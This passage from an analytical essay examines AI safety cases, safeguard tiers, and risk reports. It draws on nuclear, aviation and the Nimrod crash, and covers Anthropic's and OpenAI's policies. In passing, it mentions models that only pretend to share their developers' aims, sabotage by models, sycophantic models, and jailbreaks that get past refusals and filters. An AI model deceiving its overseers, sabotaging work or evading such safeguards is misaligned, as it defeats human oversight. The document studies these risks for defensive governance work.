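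Nuclear safety offers some support for this reply. *Quantitative AI risk assessment* recounts that a 1975 study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission was the first to put probabilities on reactor accidents systematically. Critics attacked the numbers, and the commission withdrew its support for some of the findings in 1979. But the study had concluded that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and minor faults led to the Three Mile Island accident the same year the commission withdrew its support. The estimates were useful for finding weak points even though people had good reason to distrust the totals.

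The reply makes a convincing case for writing estimates down and scoring them where possible, but doing so does not make them accurate enough for every decision. Suppose a regulator tolerated a 0.1% yearly risk of a human-caused outbreak. More than half of the 77 forecasters thought the risk was higher than that, while at least a quarter put it at 0.005% or lower. Forecasters at both ends of that range could agree to add an inexpensive filter to a model that a company was going to release anyway, but not on whether to allow a release that was acceptable only if the risk stayed below 0.1%.

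## Making the argument in a safety case

Expert estimates of catastrophic risk differ too much to settle whether a developer may release a dangerous model, and knowing how the safeguards work is not enough either. A safety case combines those estimates and that knowledge with test results in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe. It lets a reviewer see which parts of the claim have evidence behind them and which rest on opinion, but it adds no new facts about the safeguards.

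Safety cases began in Britain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Engineers now also write them for military aircraft, railways, offshore platforms and cars.

### The parts of a safety case

The author begins with a claim about the whole system and keeps dividing it into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with a test result, an analysis or a record. The argument explains why the sub-claims, if true, are good grounds for the claim above them. The author also has to state the context, such as which version of the model the case covers, who may use it and how much risk counts as acceptable. Engineers often diagram all this in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a separate symbol for each part.

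Developers who follow a standard such as DO-178B produce much of the evidence found in a safety case, but they don't have to explain why it is enough. The NASA report *Understanding and Evaluating Assurance Cases* describes the explicit argument as the main new feature of assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases.

AI researchers sometimes leave the argument out of a safety case. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template that uses evidence alone to support the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A model's failure on a set of hacking tests supports that claim only if the tests resemble real attacks and the testers got the best performance they could out of the model. A reviewer might dispute either assumption, but only if the author has written it down.

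### A worked case for biological misuse

Feakins and colleagues sketch a case that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They consider two dangers: a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and a model that can help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each danger, they argue separately about controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

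The table sets out a shorter case with the same three stages. The case's top claim is that a tier makes public use of a particular model acceptably safe with respect to biological attacks.

| Sub-claim | Evidence a developer can collect | Outcome evidence that would normally go here |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The developer has identified the main ways the model could help an attacker | Threat models, expert review | How past attackers worked and where they got help |
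| 2. Training has made the model less able or less willing to help | Records of what staff removed from the training data, refusal tests | How often people have misused models trained this way |
| 3. Filters and access controls stop most of the help that remains | Red-team attacks on the complete system | How often real attackers get through |
| 4. After release, staff notice misuse and stop it in time | Drills with staged misuse, response times | The share of real plots that staff stopped |
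| 5. The remaining risk is acceptable | Expert estimates, compared with a stated limit | The harm rate under the tier, compared with the same limit |

A developer can test sub-claims 2 to 4 reasonably well without outcome evidence, because it can observe directly whether a filter blocks a request. For sub-claim 5, it has only expert estimates, and outcome evidence would be most useful there. A low harm rate over a long enough period would support the top claim even if the developer was wrong about why the rate was low.

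Without that evidence, the argument depends on every sub-claim. If a developer is 95% sure of each of the five, and its errors are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one is false. A developer that is confident in each sub-claim can therefore easily be too confident that all five are true. One false sub-claim does not always lead to a catastrophe, since the other safeguards may be enough.

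Feakins and colleagues also show how a developer might reduce the risk in steps. A model learns about dangerous weapons from its training data, which is too large to filter completely, so the developer trains the model on human ratings of its answers. Some harmful answers still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Whoever is responsible for the risk then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, along with side effects such as a model that flatters its users.

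This procedure leaves a record of what the developer did and why, which helps anyone who wants to challenge it. But none of the steps includes a number, so a reader cannot tell how much risk the responsible person is accepting. The two training methods also change the same model, so a single jailbreak might defeat both. A stronger case would include a safeguard outside the model and test whether the same attacks get past it.

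Deciding whether a risk is acceptable takes a rule as well as a number. British safety law often requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means that whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Feakins and colleagues think this rule helps with existential risks, where even a tiny probability seems to make the expected harm infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the harm were infinite, no cost would be disproportionate and the developer could never stop reducing the risk. To use the rule, the developer has to put a finite value on the catastrophe and estimate how much each extra safeguard lowers the risk, which is again a size claim.

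### From following a process to a failure rate

A developer could replace all five rows with a single step, arguing that the risk is acceptable because they did everything the tier requires. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly object to the equivalent step in software standards, where they see a "large inductive gap". An inductive argument's premises make its conclusion likely but don't guarantee it. The gap here is between premises about how people worked and a conclusion about how often their product fails.

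They propose to narrow the gap with an argument about the product itself. One of their examples is a long-range air-to-air missile whose software must not launch it too early. The designers use two different versions of a component that could cause a premature launch. This directly lowers the failure rate, so each version can be less reliable than the pair has to be, provided that the two rarely fail together. The safety case has to support that condition separately, because the second version adds little if both often fail together.

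The engineers must then test and analyse each version to show that it works. Unless they fix something as a result, the component fails as often as before, and they have only become more confident about it. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly conclude that most arguments about software safety are about how well we know whether the software is good.

A developer that lists both a filter and a month of red-teaming as "safeguards" is counting two different things. Adding the filter to an AI model is like adding the second component, since fewer harmful answers get out. Red-teaming is like the testing, since it tells the developer more about the filter but improves it only if staff repair the holes that the red-teamers find.

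Evidence about the process still belongs in a product argument because it helps a reader decide whether to trust the tests. For the missile software, Habli, Hawkins and Kelly would check whether the testers were independent of the designers, worked systematically, and could trace each test to a safety requirement. For an AI filter, a reviewer could check whether the red-teamers worked for the team that built it, tried every prohibited use, and tested the version the company released.

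### Chance and ignorance

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly call this the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is about chance events, and is the kind that failure rates describe. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge. We can't predict the next roll of a fair die however carefully we study it, but if we don't know whether a die is fair, we can find out by rolling it many times.

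A safeguard tier involves both chance and ignorance. In an earlier example, a developer was 90% sure that a tier removed 99% of the harm, and thought there was a 10% chance that it removed only half. The 1% of harm that gets through when the tier works as intended is due to chance. The 10% reflects the developer's ignorance about how well the tier works, and it accounted for most of the 5.9% of harm that the developer should have expected to remain.

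Habli, Hawkins and Kelly want the remaining ignorance to be "commensurate" with the failure rate that the system needs. They give no formula, and they accept that judgments about confidence will always be subjective. But we can work out what "commensurate" would mean in this example. If *q* is the chance that the tier removes only half the harm, the expected share of harm remaining is 0.01(1 − *q*) + 0.5*q*. Keeping that below 2% requires *q* to be at most about 2%, so the developer would need to be 98% sure of the tier instead of 90%.

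The structure of a safety case does not show whether 90% or 98% is the right figure. Rushby (2017) mentions that Graydon and Holloway examined 12 of the many methods for calculating confidence in a whole case. But these methods require somebody's degree of belief in each part as an input, and for the risk of a catastrophe that input again comes from experts. A product argument makes it easier to see what the developer does not know, but having good reasons to trust a tier still does not show that it removes 99% of the harm.

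### Testing levels by the doubts they remove

McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, thinks we can test a system of levels by checking whether each higher level removes more uncertainty than the one below. This is easier than showing whether a software safety standard works, which he agrees nobody can do from accidents.

He distinguishes doubts about the requirements from doubts about the implementation. Engineers may not know how volcanic ash affects a radar, in which case the requirements could be wrong. Or the requirements may be right and the code may not meet them. To find doubts of either kind, McDermid uses a form of argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin:

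1. Write down a claim, such as "the software meets all its safety requirements", with the evidence for it.
2. State why the evidence supports the claim. Here, the tests covered every path through the program.
3. List the conditions under which the claim could still be false. The program might crash while running, or its data might interact in ways that the tests missed.
4. For each condition, look for further evidence that rules it out. An automated tool can search the code for possible crashes, for instance.
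5. Repeat the process for the new evidence, since the tool may have faults of its own.

The next table applies this to two simplified AI tiers. The lower one relies on trained refusals and ordinary company security. The higher one adds filters, monitoring, rapid response and weight security, as ASL-3 does.

| Source of doubt | Kind | Lower tier | Higher tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak may overcome the model's refusals | Implementation | Open | Reduced, because it must also get past the filters |
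| An attacker may keep using a jailbreak that nobody has reported | Implementation | Open | Reduced, if monitoring finds it |
| A thief may copy the weights | Implementation | Largely open | Reduced, except for state programs that target the company |
| Someone may have switched a filter off | Implementation | Does not arise | Open until staff check the logs |
| The list of prohibited uses may omit a dangerous one | Requirements | Open | Open |
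| Blocked attackers may succeed with another model | Requirements | Open | Open |

The higher tier reduces three doubts and adds one, which is that someone may have switched its filters off. If they have, the developer is roughly back at the lower tier, so the new doubt doesn't reverse the order of the tiers, and the higher tier passes McDermid's test.

This agrees with the containment argument for ASL-3, but McDermid's test is useful in more cases because it can compare tiers that contain different safeguards. If two companies use different safeguards, one company's tier ranks above the other's when it addresses every doubt that the other addresses and at least one more. If each tier addresses a doubt that the other leaves open, the test cannot rank them.

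Unlike the containment argument, the table also shows that the higher tier reduces neither of the doubts about the requirements. A third tier with even better filters wouldn't reduce them either. A developer that wanted its next tier to remove more doubt might do better to pay outside biologists to look for dangerous uses missing from the list.

We shouldn't convert the number of doubts into an amount of risk. If nearly all blocked attackers would succeed with another model, the higher tier would prevent very little harm despite reducing three doubts out of five. The people who write the list of doubts will also leave out whatever they haven't thought of, including new doubts created by a more capable model.

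The steps between levels can be uneven, as they are in aviation. Rushby counts 26 objectives for the lowest of the four levels he lists from DO-178C, then 62, 69 and 71. The top level has only two more objectives than the one below it, but developers have to meet 33 of them with independence, compared with 21. Whether the top step removes much doubt depends mostly on how many mistakes the extra independent checks would catch. Rushby wants a measure of what the lower levels lose, which a count of objectives cannot provide.

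McDermid suspects that some standards, such as the European railway software standard, would fail his test. Short observes that this standard prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, which supports McDermid's suspicion because identical measures cannot remove more doubt at SIL 4 than at SIL 3.

McDermid suggests starting with an expert review on paper, then experiments, perhaps with students, and finally data from real company projects. Each step is harder than the last, but a failure in the paper review would make the later steps unnecessary. AI developers could do that review now, since it needs only a published list of safeguards and some sceptical readers.

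### Cases written only for deployment

Feakins and colleagues complain that researchers mostly write AI safety cases to justify deploying a finished model. In such a case, the developer essentially argues that it tested the model and found nothing too alarming. Aerospace engineers also run tests, such as firing birds at an engine, but the engine is safe mainly because of decisions they made while designing it. They keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the aircraft leaves service.

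The timing of a safety case matters because a developer has fewer options late in development. Early on, it could remove information about pathogens from the training data or reject a design that would hide the model's reasoning. By the time it reviews a safety case for launch, as Google DeepMind does, it has already paid for training, and adding another filter is much cheaper than retraining the model.

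This criticism does not apply to all of the literature. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have discussed arguments about development and proposed a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Feakins and colleagues reply that separate cases could miss how one stage affects another.

An aircraft engineer can often calculate from a drawing whether a part will hold, but nobody can reliably calculate from a training plan what an AI model will be able to do. An AI safety case will therefore have to rely more on tests of the finished product than an aerospace one does, even if the developer starts writing it early. This is a reason to expect weaker safety cases, but it doesn't excuse a developer from recording its earlier decisions.

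### Arguing for safety or looking for danger

Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, worries that people whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons why it is. He expects this to be worse in AI companies, because they would probably go ahead even if they couldn't make a good case, and they would want the case to make them look good.

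Greenblatt prefers risk reports, in which a company would collect all the important evidence about its current and near-future risks, including security incidents, misbehaviour by models, and interviews with employees. The report would also cover risks the company lacks the evidence to rule out. Outside reviewers without a financial interest would check the report and what the company had removed from it. The company would not have to conclude how high the risk is.

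He also presents a good argument against his own proposal. AI companies control most of the evidence and can avoid looking for bad news. If they have to demonstrate safety, missing evidence counts against them and suggests they should pause. If they only have to report risks, they can describe the same missing evidence as "we found no compelling signs of danger", which sounds like permission to continue.

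Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers. But he expects that they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to make anyone stop them. He thinks a company should include a safety case in its risk report, along with criticism of it, and admit when it can no longer make a convincing one.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development, so Greenblatt's objection applies to how AI researchers use the method. This only partly answers the objection, because experienced safety engineers have made the same mistake. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), the safety case for Nimrod, a British military aircraft, missed obvious risks.

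A risk report is enough when a developer adds a safeguard tier to a model as a precaution, because the developer mainly needs to know where the dangers are. But a developer that uses a tier to permit a release is claiming that the remaining risk is acceptable, and it should have to argue for that claim in a safety case. Anthropic already combines the two formats to some extent in its Risk Reports, which present arguments as numbered claims.

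### OpenAI's guidelines

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, partly answers both criticisms. It proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. This is much earlier than deployment. OpenAI treats full safety cases only as an "aspirational north star" for these documents. It thinks AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

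According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), the documents have to cover three kinds of technical protection: training against misbehaviour, isolating the model, and monitoring it in real time. Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the people responsible for the training run have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority safety alert in time, and it is supposed to pause if someone discovers something that could invalidate the case.

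The dissent report is the best idea here, because it makes somebody responsible for finding what is wrong with the case. A conflict of interest remains, since the dissenter and everyone with a veto work for OpenAI. Internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors are supposed to get enough access to check them. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and they concern models that misbehave during training. The guidelines therefore do not yet provide a case that any tier is sufficient against biological misuse.

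### Do safety cases work?

If a tier needs a safety case because no outcome data support it, a critic of uncalibrated tiers can also ask what evidence there is that safety cases make systems safer.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases weak, although all three work on safety cases. The main study they found is *Understanding what it means for assurance cases to "work"* by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2017), which they say relies entirely on published literature and interviews with practitioners. The literature contains very little systematic testing, and reports of large projects that used safety cases successfully are "little more than detailed anecdotes".

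Rinehart and colleagues collected seven claims that supporters make for safety cases. These include claims that safety cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, better at organising information and allocating responsibility, and an efficient route to certification. None of the seven claims is that systems with safety cases have fewer accidents.

One reply is that the alternatives are no better supported by evidence. Graydon and Holloway found that little is known about whether software safety standards work, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note that the same is true of most safety activities. Anyone who rejected safety cases for lack of outcome data would have to reject nearly every other safety activity as well. This is a fair defence against a critic who prefers a checklist, but it gives no positive reason to trust a safety case. Writing one takes money and attention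 that a company could have spent on other protections, so a useless case would still do some harm.

The other reply is that researchers could test whether safety cases make systems safer. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins outline a study of aircraft software that compares a structured safety case with a detailed log of hazards and with the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to check whether engineers better understood how software failures contribute to accidents. Then they would count the safety incidents that the software caused over five years. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument makes hardly any difference for a familiar system, such as wheel brakes, but reduces incidents for a new one, such as software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. That result would be encouraging for AI, where almost everything is new. The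 study would be expensive, and Habli, Alexander and Hawkins are unsure whether industry would pay for it.

Until someone does such a study, a safety case is only as good as the evidence it rests on. In the worked example, the sub-claims about filters and monitoring rest on tests that the safeguards can fail, so a reviewer can learn something from the tests without trusting the method. The sub-claim that the remaining risk is acceptable has no such test. It relies on expert judgment, and putting that judgment in a safety case gives a reader who doubted the experts no reason to trust them more.

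## How tiers without feedback turn into ritual

A safety case for a high tier has no outcome evidence for its most important sub-claim, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Critics think this weakens the argument. They also expect it to change how people in the company behave, even if everyone is honest, until the tier no longer indicates whether the safeguards work.

### The causal sequence

The objection has four steps:

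1. Catastrophes are too rare to count, so the company measures whether staff did what the tier requires.
2. Managers reward what they can measure, so staff put their effort into completing and documenting the requirements.
3. When someone finds a sign that a safeguard is weak, there is no count of harm to back them up, and colleagues explain the finding away.
4. People who weren't involved read the tier as a statement about risk and make decisions based on it.

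The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described the switch from results to compliance in their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structures because outsiders expect them, whether or not the structures help with the work. Where results are hard to judge, an organisation counts something easier, as when a school counts the students who finish a course instead of finding out what they learned. Such organisations also avoid inspecting their own work closely because an inspection might embarrass them. An AI company could likewise report truthfully that a model has every protection its tier requires without knowing how many attacks those protections prevent.

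In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power argues that auditors checking compliance often cannot judge the work itself, so they assess the organisation's system for controlling it. Staff respond by making their work easy to audit, mostly by keeping records. A red-teaming exercise that produced a tidy report would pass such an audit even if the red-teamers were bad at finding jailbreaks.

Contrary findings are easier to dismiss when other checks keep passing. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that provide assurance even where it is unwarranted. They identify cases in past accidents and in everyday safety work. If strong filters pass a test 99% of the time and weak ones pass it 95% of the time, someone who was 50% sure that a filter was strong should be only 51% sure after it passes.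 A team that has just spent a month on the test will probably feel surer than that.

Lee Clarke's 1999 book *Mission Improbable* covers the last step, in which people mistake a document for control over a danger. Clarke used the term "fantasy documents" for plans for disasters that organisations had little experience of, such as nuclear war and huge oil spills. The oil industry had a clean-up plan for Alaska when the Exxon Valdez ran aground there in 1989, but crews recovered only a small part of the oil. Clarke thought such plans mainly served to persuade the public, and sometimes the planners, that the danger was under control. Engineers made a related mistake when they assumed that they had built a SIL 3 system because they had followed a SIL 3 process.

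These works make each step plausible, but they do not show how often the whole sequence happens, and none of them is about AI.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known safety case that became a ritual was for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On September 2, 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out.

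The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He concluded that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct, according to the executive summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturers had created this danger in three steps, fitting one duct in about 1969, adding another hot component in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

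The safety case should have identified the problem. The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in 2002, when work on Nimrod's had already begun. According to a passage that the London Review of Books quotes from the Review, it took nearly four years and cost over £400,000. Three organisations shared the work, and each of them failed:

- **BAE Systems**, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases. It left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including hazard H73, the risk of fire from the duct. At handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished.
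- **QinetiQ**, the independent adviser, approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports.
- **The ministry's Nimrod team** put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and approved them. It then dealt with the unfinished hazards itself and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave (2017) adds in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the approval took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the base that flew the Nimrods had helped write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The Review concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of XV230.

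People treated the safety case as paperwork and approved it because it looked complete, and the ministry kept flying an aircraft it had recorded as safe. But a lack of feedback was only part of the problem. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and the Review said the rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

The people involved also relied on outcome evidence of a kind, assuming that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. By the 3/*T* rule, even 30 years without such a fire would have ruled out only rates above one a decade for the whole fleet. For most of that time, the aircraft also lacked the permanent refuelling equipment. So collecting outcome data prevents ritual only if people know how little a clean record shows and somebody acts on the warnings.

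Haddon-Cave found similar faults in other military safety cases, and others had made some of the same complaints before him. At the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

Haddon-Cave nevertheless calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended renaming them "Risk Cases" so that their writers would stop assuming the aircraft was safe. He also recommended giving the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role in writing them. The UK's Military Aviation Authority now uses the Nimrod case in its safety-case manual, *MASSC Issue 3*, to teach common pitfalls.

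### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

AI companies have had safeguard tiers only since 2023, so there is less evidence about them, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. Anthropic's decision to drop its higher tiers in February 2026 is the most informative case. In its announcement, Anthropic gave three main reasons:

- **Ambiguous thresholds:** Models had clearly approached some thresholds, but tests could not show whether they had crossed them. In biology, models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing did not show that the risk was high either, and laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the results.
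- **Politics:** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act. Governments had instead turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.
- **Feasibility:** The higher tiers might have needed protections that no company could build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which said that security against top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

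Williams and Freund identify another reason in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI. Under the old policy, a model that crossed one of the higher thresholds would have triggered very costly protections or even a pause in development, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one.

The tier here was so expensive that declaring it would have hurt the company. This makes the label less informative, as does a tier that is too easy to satisfy, which is the usual worry about ritual. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. A label of "not crossed" reduces that chance to zero if the company would always declare a crossing, but only to 33% if it would declare half of all crossings.

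Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic made an admittedly subjective judgment about whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. There is no evidence that the judgment was wrong, but it could have been. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had mitigated the risk of models pursuing misaligned goals. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That counts against the ritual objection, since the company did much of the work without the label requiring it.

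Anthropic also considered keeping its higher tiers and defining them so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. A company that cared only about appearances would have found that option attractive.

But the rewrite also removed Anthropic's implied promise to pause if it could not keep the risk acceptable, which was the main reason Williams and Freund first reacted badly. They viewed the rewrite more favorably after reading it more closely. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company would not follow. They also valued the new Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals. They still worried that Anthropic largely grades its own work and that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their policies.

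Events in November 2026 fit the account of the incentive. Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for automated research, nine months after it adopted a policy that made such a declaration less burdensome. But its models had also improved a great deal by then, so the new policy may have made no difference. Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in the same month, even though it had dropped its general promise to pause.

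### What Anthropic's compliance review could detect

In October 2024, after a year under its first policy, Anthropic published a list of the ways it had fallen short.

| Lapse | Response |
|---|---|
| Staff finished a round of evaluations three days late | Anthropic extended the interval from three months to six |
| Staff updated the tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which arguably required it | Anthropic clarified the policy |
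| Some evaluations left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model | Staff began to track these gaps systematically |
| Evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish the required safety margin for larger models | Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions, and noted this in the new policy |

The missing techniques are the most serious lapse, because weak testing can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models, and judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk. Readers had no independent evidence for this, but they knew about the lapses only because the company disclosed them. The review could therefore find real weaknesses in how Anthropic tested its models.

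All four lapses concern evaluations of models rather than whether a safeguard worked. This is partly because Anthropic had not yet activated ASL-3, so it had fewer safeguards to check.

A critic might also object that Anthropic responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it. The company had a decent reason. Staff had rushed and done lower-quality evaluations to comply with the three-month deadline, and the company changed the rule when it noticed this.

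Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. According to the February 2026 policy, Anthropic intends this review to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", which is close to what the witness at the Ladbroke Grove inquiry complained about. The Risk Reports are more promising because Anthropic has to disclose in them noteworthy cases in which its protections differed from what it had described, and explain what this meant for overall risk. Those cases should include a filter that someone had left off for months.

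### Scoring the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of company policies. The researchers, from SaferAI, scored 12 companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion that its framework does not mention, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, two others reviewed them, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

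Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and NVIDIA 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The table shows the median score in each area and the score of a hypothetical company that copied the best existing answer to every criterion.

| Area | Median | Best existing answers combined |
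|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Scores were especially low on the criteria that matter most for feedback. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on monitoring whether safeguards remain effective, at 43%, while six companies scored 10% or less. No company scored above 25% for showing that its protections against misuse met their own thresholds. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, so an outsider could hardly tell whether they had exceeded that limit.

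Some companies weakened their feedback when they revised their frameworks. In the second version of its framework, Google DeepMind listed what it would monitor after release, including incidents of misuse, and promised to update its safety cases. The third version mentions only "post-market monitoring" and allows updates "if deemed necessary". xAI removed specific capability thresholds from its draft framework in August 2025, a month after releasing Grok 4, which exceeded those thresholds on cyber evaluations. The timing looks bad, but Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them.

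The scores cover Anthropic's policy from before its 2026 rewrite, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. A more important limitation is that the scores measure which commitments a document contains, not how good those commitments are or whether the company keeps them. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model.

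A company's score therefore doesn't establish whether its tiers have become ritual. The company could raise its score by rewriting its framework without improving any safeguard. Treating the scores as a measure of safety would be the mistake that critics of tiers warn about.

### Replies to the objection

Defenders can accept all this and still value the tiers, because tiers do more than measure risk. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop better filters for ASL-3, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic is assessing its own policy here, but the filters exist and testers can attack them. A tier may also build competence or give reviewers grounds to block a release. Graydon and Holloway thought a safety standard could "work" in these ways, among others, without anybody knowing the failure rate.

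The law can add to that leverage. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. But the fines also give developers a reason to write vaguer frameworks, which are harder to violate. These benefits justify keeping tiers and paying for the safeguards, but not treating a tier's name as an estimate of the remaining risk.

Another reply is that people can manipulate outcome measures too. Suppose customers misuse a model 100 times a year and the developer's monitoring team finds 40 cases. If the developer shrinks the team and it finds only 20, the reported count falls by half while the harm stays the same. A manager whose bonus depends on a low count has a reason to search less thoroughly.

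This reply is correct, so a developer should publish how thoroughly it looked for incidents as well as how many it found. But compliance is still the worse measure, because a completed checklist looks the same whether or not the filter works, while victims, police and independent researchers may discover an incident that a company missed or hid.

Defenders can also argue that dropping a rigid tier shows a willingness to learn, which is the opposite of ritual. Stelling and colleagues contrast Anthropic's rewrite, which the company explained extensively in public, with the poorly explained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic also kept its ASL-3 protections, so it weakened its promises about future safeguards without removing existing ones. Outsiders still have difficulty distinguishing a company that has learned that a requirement was unrealistic from one that no longer wants to meet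 it. Public reasons help because others can check them, as Williams and Freund did.

### A test for ritual

We can test whether a tier has become a ritual by asking whether any finding could change it, and whether one ever has. The Nimrod safety case fails this test. The ministry's team and QinetiQ approved it with 40% of the hazards still open, so it is hard to imagine a finding that would have stopped them.

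Current AI policies do better at allowing findings to change the tier. OpenAI sets a minimum result for each measurement of a safeguard. Anthropic's 2025 policy required staff to specify in advance what evidence would show that an ASL-3 system was operating within the accepted range of risk.

Findings have also led to actual changes at Anthropic:

| Finding | Change |
|---|---|
| Early abilities to replicate autonomously would not need ASL-3 protections (2024) | Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing |
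| Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help novices make weapons (2025) | It applied ASL-3 to the model |
| Thresholds were ambiguous and fixed lists of controls too rigid (2026) | It stopped specifying higher tiers |

These changes show that the policy responds to evidence about models and about its own rules. None of them came from finding that a safeguard stopped less misuse than expected, which would correct a claim about risk reduction. Anthropic's staff retrain filters when they learn of a new jailbreak, but they can keep doing that indefinitely without revising what they believe about the tier as a whole. OpenAI came closer to this kind of correction when it decided to revise its framework after a security incident.

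Outsiders should also be suspicious if a company's findings only ever lighten its obligations. Anthropic's record is mixed. In May 2025, the same month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the tier's security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders. But activating ASL-3 was itself burdensome, and two months earlier the company had added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programs.

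A tier that has never changed in response to a finding might be a good one, or too new to have had a problem. Suppose one in five sets of safeguards has a serious flaw and a competent review catches half of these flaws. Then one review in ten should fail. Five passes in a row would be unremarkable, because they would happen 59% of the time even with competent reviewers. Thirty in a row would happen only 4% of the time, so a run that long would suggest that the reviewers were not checking carefully.

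A company could check its reviewers without waiting for 30 reviews. It could give them a test system with a filter switched off, or with a jailbreak it knows about, and see whether they approve it.

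## Measuring the stages that come before harm

Developers can learn a lot about their safeguards from staged metrics, which are measurements made at successive points between installing a safeguard and preventing harm. For example, a company can switch off a filter in a test system to see whether its reviewers notice. It gets an answer within days, and nobody has to be hurt. Some staged metrics count precursors, observable events that come before harm and happen more often, such as near misses and blocked attempts.

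### From installation to harm

| Stage | What the developer measures | Time needed | Claim a bad result can refute | Assumption needed to reach the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running | Share of traffic that goes through the safeguard | Hours | Any claim about the traffic that bypasses it | A safeguard that is running recognises harmful requests |
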